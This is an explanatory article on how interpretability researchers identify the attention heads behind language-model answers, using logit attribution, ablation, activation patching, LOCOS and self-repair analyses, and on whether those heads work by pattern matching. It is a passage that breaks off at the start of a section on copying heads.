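# Attention heads that drive language-model answers, and whether they work by pattern matching

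## What an attention head does and what "pattern matching" can mean

A large language model is a computer program that takes text and assigns a probability to every word or word piece that could come next. Nearly all current models share a basic design, the transformer, which Vaswani and colleagues introduced in 2017. An attention head is a small unit inside a transformer that takes information from earlier places in the text and adds it at the current place. A large model has hundreds or thousands of heads, spread over many layers.

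Language models answer many questions that seem to need reasoning, yet fail on others that differ only in a trivial detail. Researchers have long disagreed about why. Some take the failures as a sign that the models merely match patterns, meaning that a question resembles text from training and the model produces whatever usually went with such text. Others think the models have learned something more general and apply it unevenly. Mechanistic interpretability, the field that tries to work out the computations inside a trained network, offers a new way to investigate this. Its researchers can now identify attention heads on which a particular answer depends and check what those heads respond to. But the results mean little until "attention head" and "pattern matching" are defined more precisely than they usually are.

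### From text to logits

The model first cuts the text into tokens, which are common words or pieces of words. Tokenizers usually attach the space before a word to the word itself, so the same word can reach the model as different tokens depending on whether a space precedes it. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of the name "Ralph", which is a single token in the middle of a sentence but two tokens, "R" and "alph", straight after an opening quotation mark.

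A language model turns each token into a vector, a list of hundreds of numbers in small models and up to tens of thousands in large ones. The vector then passes through a stack of layers, each containing a set of attention heads and an MLP (multi-layer perceptron), a block of artificial neurons. The heads and the MLP each compute something from the vector and add the result to it. Researchers call the running total at each position the residual stream. Later layers can read what earlier layers added. The MLP works on one position at a time, so only the heads carry information between positions. If an answer depends on a name forty words back, some head or chain of heads carried that name forward.

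After the last layer, the model multiplies the residual stream at the final position by one more matrix to get a raw score, called a logit, for every token in its vocabulary. The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities by raising *e* to the power of each logit and dividing each result by their total. Since the final residual stream is a sum, each logit is a sum too. In *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*, Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024) write it as the sum of the direct contributions of every head, every MLP and the original token vector.

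To study a choice between two answers, researchers usually take the logit difference, which is the score for the correct answer minus the score for a wrong one. Anything that raises both scores equally cancels out. For example, a head might raise the scores for "North" and "South" equally because the sentence calls for a compass word, without affecting the choice between them.

The sum counts only what a head adds directly to the final scores. Later heads and MLPs also use the head's output, so the head's full effect can be larger or smaller than its direct contribution, or opposite in sign.

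### One head, step by step

A head has four matrices, which training sets: W_Q, W_K, W_V and W_O. At the current position *i*, the head multiplies the residual stream xᵢ by W_Q to get a query. At every position *j* up to and including the current one, it multiplies the residual stream by W_K to get a key and by W_V to get a value. The dot product of the query with each key (multiply the two lists entry by entry and add up) gives a score for each position. The head divides the scores by √d, where *d* is the length of the query, often 64 or 128, and puts them through softmax. The results are the attention weights aᵢⱼ, which are all positive and add up to 1. The head's output is then

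outputᵢ = Σⱼ aᵢⱼ (xⱼ W_V) W_O

or, in words, each position's attention weight times its value vector passed through the output matrix, summed over positions.

The formula has two halves. W_Q and W_K, which form the QK (query-key) circuit, appear only in the attention weights, so together they determine where the head reads. W_V and W_O, which form the OV (output-value) circuit, determine what the head writes after reading from a position. Elhage and colleagues, who introduced the split, stress that the two circuits are mathematically separable. If two current positions attend equally to the same earlier token, they receive the same information from it.

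The text "The painting is North of Ali. Ali turns around. The painting is" could continue with "North" or "South". "North" is correct, because turning around does not move the painting. Studdiford and Lupyan (2026), in *Reasoning as Pattern Matching*, put questions of this kind to people and to language models. Suppose a head at the last word has a query of (2, 2, 0, 0) and, for simplicity, can read from only three positions. With invented keys of (1, 0, 3, 1) for "painting", (2, 2, 0, 1) for "North" and (0, 2, 1, 0) for "Ali", the sums are as follows. The last two columns give what the OV circuit would add to each logit if the head read from that position alone.

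| Position | Query · key | Divided by √4 | Attention weight | Adds to "North" | Adds to "South" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| painting | 2 | 1 | 0.042 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| North | 8 | 4 | 0.844 | 3.0 | 0 |
| Ali | 4 | 2 | 0.114 | 0 | 0 |

The head reads mostly from "North". Its output, a weighted sum, adds 2.55 to the logit for "North" and 0.02 to the logit for "South", so it contributes 2.53 to the logit difference. Suppose the rest of the model gives "North" a logit of 4 and "South" a logit of 5, perhaps because "turns around" often goes with a reversal. Without the head, the logit difference is −1, so the model ranks the wrong answer higher and "North" gets 27% of the probability shared by the two words. With the head, the difference is +1.53 and "North" gets 82%, so a single head can drive an answer by changing which word the model ranks higher.

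### What a head matches

Every attention head compares a query with keys, so every transformer does matching, even one that never makes a mistake. The presence of matching therefore doesn't show whether a model reasons. To judge that, we have to look at what information the queries and keys contain.

In the simplest case, that information is little more than the tokens themselves. Elhage and colleagues studied models with a single layer of heads and no MLPs, and found that such a model amounts to a huge table of three-token patterns: an earlier token, the current token and the next one. This is pattern matching in a very literal sense, and it produces characteristic errors because a head's OV circuit adds the same thing whenever the head reads from a given word, whatever the current word is. If one head makes "mind" more likely after "keep … in" and "bay" more likely after "keep … at", it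 must also make "keep … in bay" and "keep … at mind" more likely.

Deeper models have more to match on, because the residual stream at each position already holds whatever earlier layers added. In *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025) wrote the residual stream of Anthropic's model Claude 3.5 Haiku as a sum of features, which are directions that go with recognisable properties of the text. They then calculated how much each pair of query feature and key feature adds to a head's attention score. One of their prompts mentions an Aunt Mary Sue and breaks off after a second "Aunt Mary", which the model completes with "Sue". Two separate matches contribute to the attention on the earlier "Sue". One is based on a particular word and pairs the token "Mary" on the query side with "token after Mary" on the key side. The other is based on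 a category and pairs "name of an aunt or uncle" on the query side with the same feature on the key side.

The matched property can be even more abstract. When Haiku answers a multiple-choice question about the year World War II ended, the relevant heads match on a feature that Kamath and colleagues label "correct answer", which is active on the text of the right option. Turning that feature down on the right option and up on a wrong one changes the model's answer. Jermyn, Lindsey and colleagues, in *Progress on Attention*, consider multiple choice the clearest case where the interesting logic is almost entirely in where a head reads, rather than in what it copies. The match doesn't explain how the model identified the right answer, since some earlier part of the model had to mark "1945" as correct. Kamath and colleagues traced that mark to features for 1945 and for the end of the war, but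 could not trace it further through the part of the activity that their features did not capture. A head can match on a very abstract property that an earlier layer produced by recalling a stored fact.

One of their results fits neither side of the usual contrast. When Haiku was asked whether a banana is yellow, the team found "concordance heads", which read from "banana" more strongly when the stated colour suits it, and "discordance heads", which do so when the colour does not. They found no clear sign that Haiku recalls the colour of bananas and compares it with the stated one. The same heads took part in checking that 18 + 5 = 23, where a feature for numbers five apart matched the "5". These heads therefore match on whether two things agree, for both fruit and sums. Kamath and colleagues call the conclusion preliminary and do not yet know how many kinds of agreement the heads cover.

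A single head can match on more than one property. In *Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances*, Lee, Belinkov and colleagues (2026) gave the open model Llama 3.1-8B lists of nine objects in lettered boxes (the jam is in box Z, for example) and asked which box held a given object. For heads that often read from the right box, they compared how queries vary together with the right key and with wrong keys, holding other properties fixed. The difference isolates the part of the match that one property accounts for. One part encoded order, so the query for the second object on the list matches the second box whatever the object is. Another encoded the object's identity. Exchanging either part between two boxes moved some of the head's attention from one box to the other, and exchanging both moved most of it. The same head can therefore use both position in a list,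 which is abstract because any object can fill it, and the identity of a particular object, such as jam. Whether such a head is "abstract" or "a pattern matcher" probably has no single answer, and it is better to ask how much it relies on each property.

A single head may also not be the right unit. Jermyn and colleagues trained a substitute for the attention layers of an 18-layer model, using many small features. They compared a version in which each feature could draw on several heads with one that tied each feature to a single head. The single-head version usually needed two to four times as many active features for the same accuracy, and its features were harder to interpret. They also found signs that where a head reads and what information it carries go together in practice, even though they can mathematically vary separately. They present this as early work, but it suggests that "the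 head that does X" is often shorthand, and that many functions are spread across groups of heads.

### Four ways to change a question

The natural way to learn what a model responds to is to change one thing in a question and see whether the answer changes. Four kinds of things can be changed, and mixing them up causes a lot of confusion.

| What changes | Example | Correct answer |
|---|---|---|
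| Exact tokens | "North" becomes "north" | The same |
| Content | The painting becomes a mountain | The same |
| Format | The blank becomes a multiple-choice question, or the text is in French | The same, in its new form |
| Abstract relation | "North of Ali" becomes "South of Ali" | Different |

Changes in content are harder to interpret because they alter both the tokens and the meaning. Swapping "painting" for "mountain" gives the model a new token, but it also changes what the sentence is about. A painting suggests a room, where people seldom think in compass directions, and a mountain suggests a landscape, where they often do. Studdiford and Lupyan explain such differences this way. A model that treats the two sentences differently may be responding to their meaning, so sensitivity to content is not the same as matching on surface form. To test for surface form, an experimenter has to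 change the tokens and keep the meaning, which is possible by changing capitalization or spacing. Synonyms only come close to keeping the meaning, and a translation also changes the format.

Swapping "North" for "South" changes the word as well as the relation, so a head that reacts to the swap may be reacting only to the word. To show that the head tracks the relation, the experimenter would have to express the relation in several ways ("to the north of", or "Ali is South of the painting") and find the same reaction each time.

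A change in a head's effect shows that the content made a difference, but not how it did so, as the invented head from the example illustrates. Suppose the key for "mountain" gives a score of 3 after scaling, where the key for "painting" gave 1, and nothing else changes. The attention weights must still add up to 1, so a higher weight on the noun leaves less for the rest. The weight on "North" falls from 0.844 to 0.665, and the head's contribution to the logit difference falls from 2.53 to 2.00. By this measure the head is sensitive to content, but it still reads mainly from the word for the relation and still favours the right answer. The noun has reduced the head's effect only by taking attention away from that word.

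### What each account predicts

People who say that language models match patterns may mean at least two things. The first is that a model relies on which tokens tend to occur together. It completes a story about a glass with "breaks" because "glass" and "break" often appear near each other. Such a surface matcher should change its answer when irrelevant wording changes. It should also tend to keep its answer when a relevant change leaves most of the words the same. If someone in the story knocks over a lamp next to the glass, it will still tend to predict that the glass breaks.

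Studdiford and Lupyan favour the second account, in which the whole situation, including its meaning, cues the response, and the model relates the situation to knowledge at various levels of abstraction. Such a system's responses should vary with content but need not vary with capitalization.

Both contrast with the idea that the model has an abstract mechanism, such as a representation of "X is North of Y" with slots that anything can fill. Psychologists and philosophers call this property role-filler independence. An abstract mechanism should give the same answer for a painting, a mountain or an object with a made-up name, and a different answer when the relation changes. It should also work on content that never appeared in training.

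Swapping a noun can provide evidence against a purely abstract mechanism, but it cannot distinguish between the two kinds of pattern matching, because both predict a change. Respelling or reformatting the question separates them better. Transfer to new content is the most demanding test for an abstract mechanism, but it is hard to be sure that any content is new to a model trained on much of the internet.

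In the table above, a detail is "irrelevant" if changing it doesn't change the correct answer. In ordinary life, details often matter. A glass is more likely to break on tile than on carpet, so a reasoner who ignored the floor would do worse. A habit of using every detail can therefore work well in general and still produce errors on questions designed so that a detail makes no difference.

### Competence and performance

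These predictions concern a mechanism working alone, but a model's answer depends on many heads and MLPs at once, and on a prompt that may suit the model badly. Cognitive scientists have long dealt with a similar gap between what people know and what they do. In linguistics, Noam Chomsky distinguished in 1965 between competence, which is a speaker's knowledge of the language, and performance, which is how the speaker uses it on a given occasion. A native speaker who blurts out "swimmed" still knows the past tense of "swim".

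Firestone (2020), in *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons*, applied the distinction between performance and competence to machines. He points out that two systems may behave alike for different reasons, or behave differently despite having similar abilities. For example, infants drop their toys as if they didn't expect them to fall, but they stare longer at an object that seems to float unsupported. Their poor motor control had hidden their knowledge that unsupported objects fall, and the staring test revealed it because it didn't depend on motor control.

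Millière and Rathkopf (2024), in *Anthropocentric bias in language model evaluation*, define performance and competence without requiring a machine to "know" anything. Performance is how closely a system's behaviour meets a standard of success on a task, and competence is the system's computational capacity to meet that standard under ideal conditions. Each can occur without the other. For example, a program with a large enough table of memorised sums can pass any addition test of fixed length, but it has no competence at addition because it has no way to work out a sum that isn't in the table.

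A model's failure on a test can mislead just as easily about what it can do. Millière and Rathkopf describe an experiment by Hu and Frank on whether models track grammatical agreement. One version asks the model which is the better sentence, "Every child has studied" or "Every child have studied", and has it reply with a number. The other compares the probabilities that the model gives to the two sentences, without asking it anything. The second method often makes the model look better, since the first also tests whether the model can judge sentences. *Prompting is not a substitute for probability measurements in large language models*, a paper from 2023, suggests that a model's probabilities reflect its competence and its answers to prompts reflect its performance. The survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) makes the same point about tests of whether models follow another person's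 mistaken beliefs, where a model may be unable to reply in the required form but still rank the possible endings correctly.

A model can also fail a test because something inside it interferes with a method it has learned. Millière and Rathkopf cite work on small transformers that learned modular addition, in which sums wrap around like the hours on a clock. The networks had already formed a general method, but memorised answers were still interfering with it, and test scores stayed low until those answers faded. This complicates the dispute about pattern matching, because the same network contained both the abstract mechanism and the stored examples, and its score reflected the mixture.

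The danger of this distinction is that a determined defender can attribute every mistake to performance. One of Firestone's own examples shows how to guard against this. Chimpanzees do not learn to speak, but their vocal tract might be the reason, so researchers raised one among people and taught him sign language. He learned some words but no grammar. With the most likely alternative explanation ruled out, his failure was good evidence of a missing ability. Anyone who blames a model's errors on the prompt should similarly test the model with a better prompt.

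*Competence-Based Analysis of Language Models* (2023) defines competence in terms of causes, which suits the study of heads better. On this view, performance on a task reflects competence when properties relevant to the task cause it and other properties don't affect it. Answers alone give only indirect evidence of causes, since two models can give the same answer to every question in a test, one because it represents the relation and the other because its training data contained enough similar sentences. To tell them apart, researchers intervene inside the model, by removing a head's contribution (ablation) or by replacing its output with its output on a different prompt (activation patching).

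## How researchers find the heads behind an answer

A model with 32 layers of 32 heads has 1,024 heads, any of which could matter for a given answer. Researchers narrow them down by recording where each head reads and what it writes as the model answers, or by changing a head's output and checking whether the answer changes. Recording takes little compute, but it can't show whether the rest of the model uses what a head writes. Changing the output can show this, though the result depends on what replaces the original output and on how later layers react.

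### Attention weights and direct contributions

The simplest method is to look at the attention weights aᵢⱼ. The invented head from the painting example puts a weight of 0.844 on "North", which makes it an obvious candidate. But the weights come from the QK circuit alone, so they don't show what the OV circuit writes. They also don't reflect the length of the value vectors, and a large weight on a very short vector changes little. Ferrando and colleagues report that researchers generally consider raw attention weights an unfaithful explanation of a model's behaviour. Some newer measures multiply each weight by the length of the vector it applies to.

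Direct logit attribution measures what a head writes. A head's share of a token's logit is the dot product of the head's output with that token's column in the model's last matrix:

direct contribution to token w = outputᵢ · u_w

where u_w is the column for w. Subtracting the figure for the wrong answer gives the head's direct contribution to the logit difference. Because a head's output is a sum over positions, researchers can also split the contribution by the word it came from. One run of the model is enough to score every head. Tan, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *HydraHead*, scored heads this way on a task of retrieving an answer from a long text, and found that only a few heads in a given layer contributed much while many of their neighbours did almost nothing.

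This method misses a head's effects through later layers. For example, an early head may mark "North" as the relevant word without writing anything that favours an answer, and a later head may depend on that mark. The method is also slightly inexact because most models divide the residual stream by a number proportional to its length just before the last matrix, a step called LayerNorm or RMSNorm. That number depends on every head and MLP, so researchers usually hold it at its original value to keep the contributions separate.

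### Removing a head

Ablation replaces a head's output with some other vector *r*, lets the later layers run as usual and measures the damage:

effect = logit difference (intact) − logit difference (output replaced by *r*)

Zero ablation sets *r* to a vector of zeros. Mean ablation sets it to the head's average output over many prompts, and resample ablation sets it to the head's output on one other prompt.

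The choice can greatly change the measured effect. Suppose the invented head adds 2.53 to the logit difference when the text contains "North" and subtracts 2.53 when it contains "South", and that no later layer uses its output. Zero ablation lowers the logit difference from 1.53 to −1. Mean ablation over an even mix of "North" and "South" prompts does the same, because the two contributions cancel, but it keeps anything the head adds on every prompt, such as a general push towards compass words. Resampling from a "South" prompt replaces +2.53 with −2.53, which lowers the logit difference to −3.53 and doubles the measured effect from 2.53 to 5.06.

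*Every Ablation Is a Dose* (Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu, 2026) puts these interventions on one scale. For two prompts with opposite answers, a dose of +1 leaves the component at its normal value, 0 sets it halfway between its values on the two prompts, and −1 gives it the value from the opposite prompt. Zero and mean ablation apply a dose that varies from prompt to prompt, and the experimenter usually doesn't know what it is.

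Ablation can also put the model into a state that no text would produce. Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, zero-ablated a head in the last layer of the small model Pythia-160M, so only the final normalisation could respond to the change. The correct word's logit sometimes rose, even though the head had been pushing it up. Removing the head had reduced the norm of the residual stream, so the normalisation divided by a smaller number and amplified everything that remained. For another head in that layer, on the tokens where that head mattered most, this amplification occurred every time with zero ablation, 98.75% of the time with mean ablation and 90.66% of the time with resampling. Rushing and Nanda therefore advise against zero ablation, or suggest freezing the normalisation.

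### Swapping activations between two prompts

Activation patching uses a pair of prompts chosen to differ in one respect. Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, describe it as three runs. The first is on a clean prompt, such as "The Eiffel Tower is in", and saves the output of every head. The second is on a corrupted prompt, such as "The Colosseum is in". The third repeats the corrupted prompt but gives one head its saved output from the clean run. If "Paris" comes back, that head carried information that matters for the answer. The usual score is the share of the logit difference (LD) that the patch restores:

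restored share = (LD patched − LD corrupted) / (LD clean − LD corrupted)

For the painting example, the clean prompt says "North of Ali" and the corrupted one says "South of Ali". With invented logits, the runs might come out like this:

| Run | "North" | "South" | Logit difference | Restored share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 6.2 | 4.7 | +1.5 | 1 |
| Corrupted | 4.6 | 6.1 | −1.5 | 0 |
| Corrupted, head A patched | 5.5 | 5.2 | +0.3 | 0.6 |
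| Corrupted, head B patched | 5.6 | 7.1 | −1.5 | 0 |

Head A restores 1.8 of the 3 points that separate the first two runs. Head B raises both words by one point, so it scores zero. Head B would seem to help if the score were based on probability instead. If all other words together count for as much as one word with a logit of 6, patching head B raises the probability of "North" from 10% to 14% and lowers the combined probability of those other words.

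Experimenters can also patch in the opposite direction, by putting a head's corrupted output into the clean run. The two directions can give different results. If either of two heads can supply the answer alone, corrupting one of them in the clean run doesn't change the answer, so neither looks important. Restoring one of them in the corrupted run brings the answer back, so both look important. If the answer needs both heads, corrupting either one removes it, but restoring only one doesn't bring it back.

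Patching only finds heads whose output differs between the two prompts. In the example, both prompts require a compass word, so patching misses a head that detects this requirement, because the head does the same thing in both runs. The choice of prompts therefore determines which kind of head a search can find. Researchers can change "North" to "South" to look for heads that carry the relation or the word for it, or "painting" to "mountain" to look for heads that respond to content.

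### Paths, gradients and masks

Activation patching gives a head's total effect but not the route it takes. Path patching changes what one component receives from another and leaves the rest alone. In a model with a single layer, Ferrando and colleagues write the logits as

logits = head · W_U + MLP(head + x) · W_U + x · W_U

where W_U is the last matrix and *x* is the original token vector. The head's output appears twice. Replacing only the first copy gives the direct effect, and replacing only the second gives the indirect effect through the MLP. In a deeper model, the experimenter records what an earlier head sends to a later one on the corrupted prompt, then repeats the clean run with only that message replaced.

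This precision requires a lot of computation. In a model with 32 layers of 32 heads, more than 500,000 pairs of heads lie in different layers, before counting MLPs or longer chains. An automated version called ACDC removes connections one at a time and keeps those whose removal matters. Researchers call the remaining network of heads, MLPs and connections a circuit. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) reports that extracting 75 circuits with ACDC took about 736 hours of GPU time.

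Attribution patching replaces all these separate runs with an estimate. It computes how steeply the logit difference rises or falls with each component's output, and multiplies that slope by the change that patching would make:

estimated effect = (corrupted output − clean output) · slope of the logit difference

Two forward runs and one backward run give an estimate for every connection. The estimate assumes that the slope stays constant, which is often false in attention. Suppose a head divides its attention between two words with scores of 8 and 0, so the first gets 99.97%. The slope there is close to zero. If patching lowers the first score by 10, attribution patching predicts that the attention weight will fall by 0.003, but it falls by 0.88. A variant called EAP-IG reduces the problem by averaging slopes at several points between the two outputs.

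All these methods usually score heads or connections one at a time, which can miss heads that only matter in combination. Learned masks select a whole set at once. Zou, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *A Mechanistic Study of Language Model Introspection*, added a vector for some concept at one of ten positions inside a model and had the model report the position, or "none" if nothing had changed. To find heads that control whether the model reports a change, they combined a run with the added vector and a clean run:

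new output = clean output + m × (output with the vector − clean output)

A head with *m* = 1 takes its output from the altered run, and a head with *m* = 0 keeps its own. Training adjusted all the *m*s together to make reports of a position more likely, with exactly 32 heads set to 1. Gradients cannot pass through a hard choice between 0 and 1, so the team used a standard workaround, making the hard choice on the forward run but treating it as smooth when updating. A second mask, for the opposite swap, suppressed reports. Both masks worked on held-out concepts and tokens, and changed the answers more than random sets of 32 heads from the same layers did. The team also patched heads individually to find which ones select the position, and only one or two per model stood out.

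A mask shows that a set of heads is enough to produce an effect, but not that it is the only such set. The experimenter also chooses the size of the set. Random sets are easy to beat, and beating them doesn't rule out that a quite different set of 32 heads would have worked nearly as well.

### LOCOS, a comparison of ways to rank heads

In *Logit-Contribution Scoring Identifies Non-Literal Retrieval Heads*, Gema, Alex and Minervini (2026) compared several ways of ranking heads. Their task hides one relevant fact, the "needle", in a text of 1,000 to 5,000 tokens. The questions come from the NoLiMa benchmark, which requires the model to use the needle's meaning because matching words is not enough. For instance, the model might have to use the fact that Yuki lives near the Eiffel Tower to answer who lives in Paris. An older score by Wu and colleagues credits a head when the token it attends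 to most is the token the model writes next. By this score, the best head averaged 0.97 on literal retrieval and 0.03 on NoLiMa.

Logit-Contribution Scoring (LOCOS) applies direct logit attribution to each source position *j* and compares the needle with the rest of the text:

φⱼ = aⱼ (xⱼ W_V W_O) · u_answer

score = average of [ sum of φⱼ over the needle − n/(N − n) × sum of φⱼ elsewhere ]

*n* is the length of the needle, *N* is the number of positions, and the average is over all steps where the model writes a correct answer token. The factor n/(N − n) scales the rest of the text down to the length of the needle. The subtraction removes heads that promote the answer regardless of where they attend.

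Gema and colleagues illustrate the difference with two heads that both read from "Eiffel Tower" when the answer is "Yuki". Head A has an attention weight of 0.30, but its output does not promote "Yuki", so φ is about 0. Head B has a weight of 0.08, but its output strongly promotes "Yuki", so φ is 1.3. Ranking by attention puts A first, while LOCOS puts B first.

To compare the rankings, the team ablated the top heads from each by replacing each head's query with its average query, which makes the head attend roughly evenly to the whole text. They then tested the model on 800 new questions and scored its answers with ROUGE-L, which runs from 0 to 1 and reflects the longest sequence of words shared with the correct answer. The results for the open model Qwen3-8B were as follows.

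| Ranking used to choose 50 heads | ROUGE-L after ablation |
|---|---|
| No ablation | 0.401 |
| Token matching, scored on literal retrieval | 0.292 |
| Token matching, scored on NoLiMa | 0.337 |
| Attention to the needle against the rest of the text | 0.148 |
| LOCOS | 0.000 |

Random sets of heads, whatever their size, left the score between 0.358 and 0.402. The heads identified by the best existing attention-based method were therefore far less important than those LOCOS found. But the comparison with 0.292 overstates what the OV circuit adds, because the ranking that reached 0.148 uses the same contrast as LOCOS with attention weights alone. About half of the improvement therefore came from dropping the requirement that tokens match.

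The advantage also varied by model. LOCOS clearly beat the attention-only version on three of six models and roughly tied with it on two. On Gemma-3-27B, LOCOS fell behind as the team removed more heads. Removing 20 heads lowered ROUGE-L to 0.118 with the attention-only ranking but only to 0.369 with LOCOS. The team tested whether this was because LOCOS ignores what later layers do to a head's output. Correcting for this narrowed the gap when they removed many heads but put worse heads at the top of the list, so the exception remains largely unexplained.

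LOCOS selects heads that raise the logit of the correct answer, so removing them should lower that logit whether or not they retrieve anything. To answer this objection to the test, Gema and colleagues ablated the heads at the bottom of the ranking, which they say also contribute strongly to the answer, but mainly from outside the needle. Performance stayed close to normal, as it did when random heads were removed.

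This control helps but is imperfect. A head also gets a negative score if it reads the needle and makes the answer less likely, and removing such a head should do no harm. The form of ablation also matters, because a head that gathers small contributions from across the text may lose little when its attention is made even, whereas a head that depends on the needle loses nearly everything. Other results address the objection better. Removing the top heads barely affected arithmetic or the recall of facts from training, but on Qwen3-8B it cut accuracy from 0.55 to 0.08 on MuSiQue, a benchmark of questions that combine several paragraphs. The team had not used MuSiQue to choose the heads. Across two such benchmarks and six models, though, LOCOS produced the largest drop in only six of twelve cases.

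Gema and colleagues also patched heads one at a time on two of the models, comparing prompts that contained the needle with prompts in which it was missing or scrambled. Both methods tended to select heads in late layers, but their top-ten lists shared only two heads on Qwen3-8B and three on Gemma-3-12B. The team concludes that the LOCOS heads matter as a group but are not necessarily essential individually.

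### Why the methods disagree

LOCOS and patching disagree partly because they measure different effects. LOCOS counts only a head's direct contribution, while patching counts its total effect, including everything later layers do with its output. On Gemma-3-12B, LOCOS gave high scores to several heads in the first layer that patching did not flag. The experiments don't show whether later layers cancel what these heads write, which would mean LOCOS overestimates them, or other heads do the same job, which would mean patching one head at a time underestimates them.

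Two searches can disagree even when both use activation patching. Zhang and Nanda showed this with a task called indirect object identification (IOI). Given "When John and Mary went to the office, John gave a book to", the model should continue with "Mary". Wang and colleagues had traced the circuit for this task in the small model GPT-2 in a study published in 2023, so Zhang and Nanda could check their results against a known list of heads. They corrupted the second "John" either by swapping in the other name or by adding random noise to its vector. With each method, they counted the heads that stood out for their effect on the probability of the right name.

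| Kind of head | Heads in the known circuit | Found with a name swap | Found with noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Name mover: copies the right name to the output | 3 | 1 | 0 |
| Duplicate token: detects the repeated name | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| S-inhibition: steers attention away from the repeated name | 4 | 3 | 2 |
| Negative name mover: pushes against the right name | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| Induction: finds what followed an earlier occurrence | 2 | 1 | 1 |

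Each search found six of the thirteen heads, but the two sets differed. Both searches missed most of the name movers, the heads that write the answer. Wang and colleagues had needed path patching and a lot of manual inspection to find them all.

Noise can also make a helpful head look harmful. One head in the first layer normally helps by detecting that "John" occurs twice, but adding noise to the vector it reads largely removed this behaviour and made the head seem to harm the answer. Zhang and Nanda therefore recommend swapping in similar words, which keeps the prompt natural. They also prefer the logit difference to probability. A corrupted prompt often leaves the right answer with a probability near zero, which can't fall much further, so a head that lowers the right answer's score is easy to miss. Swapping names revealed both negative name movers when measured by logit difference, but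 only one when measured by probability.

### When other parts of the model compensate

Ablation can understate how much a head contributes directly to an answer, because later layers may compensate for its removal. In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) removed whole attention layers from a model with 7 billion parameters while it completed 1,209 factual prompts, such as which sport a given athlete played. For most layers and prompts, the logit of the model's preferred answer fell by less than the layer had been contributing, even though ablation also disrupts whatever relied on the removed layer. When they removed attention layer 18, attention layer 20 began to contribute more. Some late MLPs that normally lower the leading answer's logit also lowered it less. At middle layers, the two responses together offset about 70% of the loss.

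Researchers call this self-repair. Rushing and Nanda measure it for single heads as

self-repair = change in the correct logit − change in the head's direct contribution

If a head contributes 0.5 to a logit and removing it lowers the logit by only 0.2, self-repair is −0.2 − (−0.5) = 0.3. Researchers found self-repair in many later layers across several model families, on ordinary text as well as special tasks. It was rarely complete, varied widely from one token to the next, and sometimes exceeded the head's original contribution. The researchers roughly estimate that changes in the final normalisation alone could make up for 30% of a head's direct contribution.

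Simple arithmetic can produce "repair" after a head is removed, without any part of the model detecting the damage. Suppose a head adds *x* to a logit and a later neuron responds to the head's output by subtracting 0.7*x*. Removing the head also stops the subtraction, so the logit falls by 0.3*x* instead of *x*, even though no other part has taken over the head's function. Rushing and Nanda found small groups of neurons that behave this way.

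Self-repair can hide heads as well as make them look weak. In the IOI circuit, removing all three name movers lowers the logit difference by only 0.28 from 2.57, because eight backup heads compensate. Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Co-Ablation*, prove that measurements of each head in the intact model cannot always distinguish a dormant backup from a head with no role. They instead measure each head's ablation effect twice, with the main heads present and with them removed, and rank heads by how much the effect grows. They scored each ranking by the probability that it places a randomly chosen backup above a randomly chosen other head, where guessing gives 0.5. Ordinary ablation scored 0.60, attribution patching 0.65 and the new method 0.94. The new method's score fell to 0.40 when they replaced the main heads in the test with three unrelated heads whose removal did similar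 damage, so it doesn't just respond to damage in general. The method requires knowing the main heads in advance.

Ahmad and colleagues argue that these backups don't switch on at all. In four models that judged statements true or false, one or two neurons carried slightly more than half of the effect on the verdict. The team varied the signal in those neurons gradually and measured how much each of 81 later components supported the verdict. For 68 of them, the contribution followed a straight line:

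contribution = own + γ × dose

In 52 cases γ was negative, so the component supported the verdict more as the main signal weakened. If a component had switched on only after damage, its support would have stayed flat and then risen. Seven of the ten IOI heads that the team could test showed the same pattern, all with a negative γ.

The two accounts are compatible. A head with own = 2 and γ = −2 contributes nothing at the normal dose of 1, so it looks dormant. It contributes 2 when the signal is removed, even though its response to the signal never changed. The evidence for straight-line responses is limited, since most of it comes from one true-or-false task, from components selected for the words they promote, and from doses within the normal range.

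Rushing and Nanda point out that a few heads usually matter far more than the rest, so researchers may still identify them even after greatly underestimating their importance. Researchers are more likely to miss heads of borderline importance. If removing a single head has no effect, that is only weak evidence that the head is unimportant, unless the experimenter has also looked for components that substitute for it.

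### How stable the circuits are

The same method, applied to the same model and task, can return different circuits when the prompts change. Researchers usually measure the overlap of two circuits by the Jaccard index, which is the number of connections in both divided by the number in at least one. *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation* (2025) reports an average of 0.80 when the prompts were paraphrased, so about a fifth of the connections found in at least one circuit were not in both. Resampling the same prompts with replacement gave less stable circuits, which also reproduced the model's behaviour less well. Circuits were noticeably less stable in larger models.

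Some of this variation is noise that better methods can reduce. *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* (2026) drew four sets of 1,000 prompts from a pool of about 10,000 and found that circuits from a new method, CEAP, were more consistent across the sets than those from EAP-IG and matched the model's behaviour about equally well. But different sentence templates for the same task still led to distinct circuits. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026) also found that circuits differed between variants of a single task. A circuit from one variant remained faithful to the model on another in fewer than half of the pairs tested.

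Circuits that look different may still do the same thing. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, circuits found from different draws of prompts worked almost equally well on each other's prompts, with transfer ratios between 0.990 and 1.017. *CircuitSteer* (2026), which studied circuits of learned features instead of heads, found a more extreme case. When it replaced the comparison prompts with unrelated web text, the connections in the new and original circuits had an overlap of only 0.07, but the circuits still changed the model's tone in a similar way. On a second task, about flattery in multiple-choice answers, the search failed completely with unrelated comparison text.

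These results affect any claim that a model uses different heads for one kind of question and for a reworded version of it. The search will find somewhat different lists of heads for the two wordings even if the model treats them alike. To show a real difference, an experimenter also needs to run the search on two samples of the same kind of question and check that the lists for the two wordings differ clearly more than the lists for the two samples.

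## Heads that match and copy earlier text

The best-understood attention heads find an earlier place in the text that resembles the current one and copy from it. Researchers have mostly studied these heads on tasks where the answer already appears in the prompt, so a model can solve them by matching and copying. On such tasks, researchers can identify precisely what a head matches, sometimes down to the token. But the results don't show what the same model does when no earlier text contains the answer.

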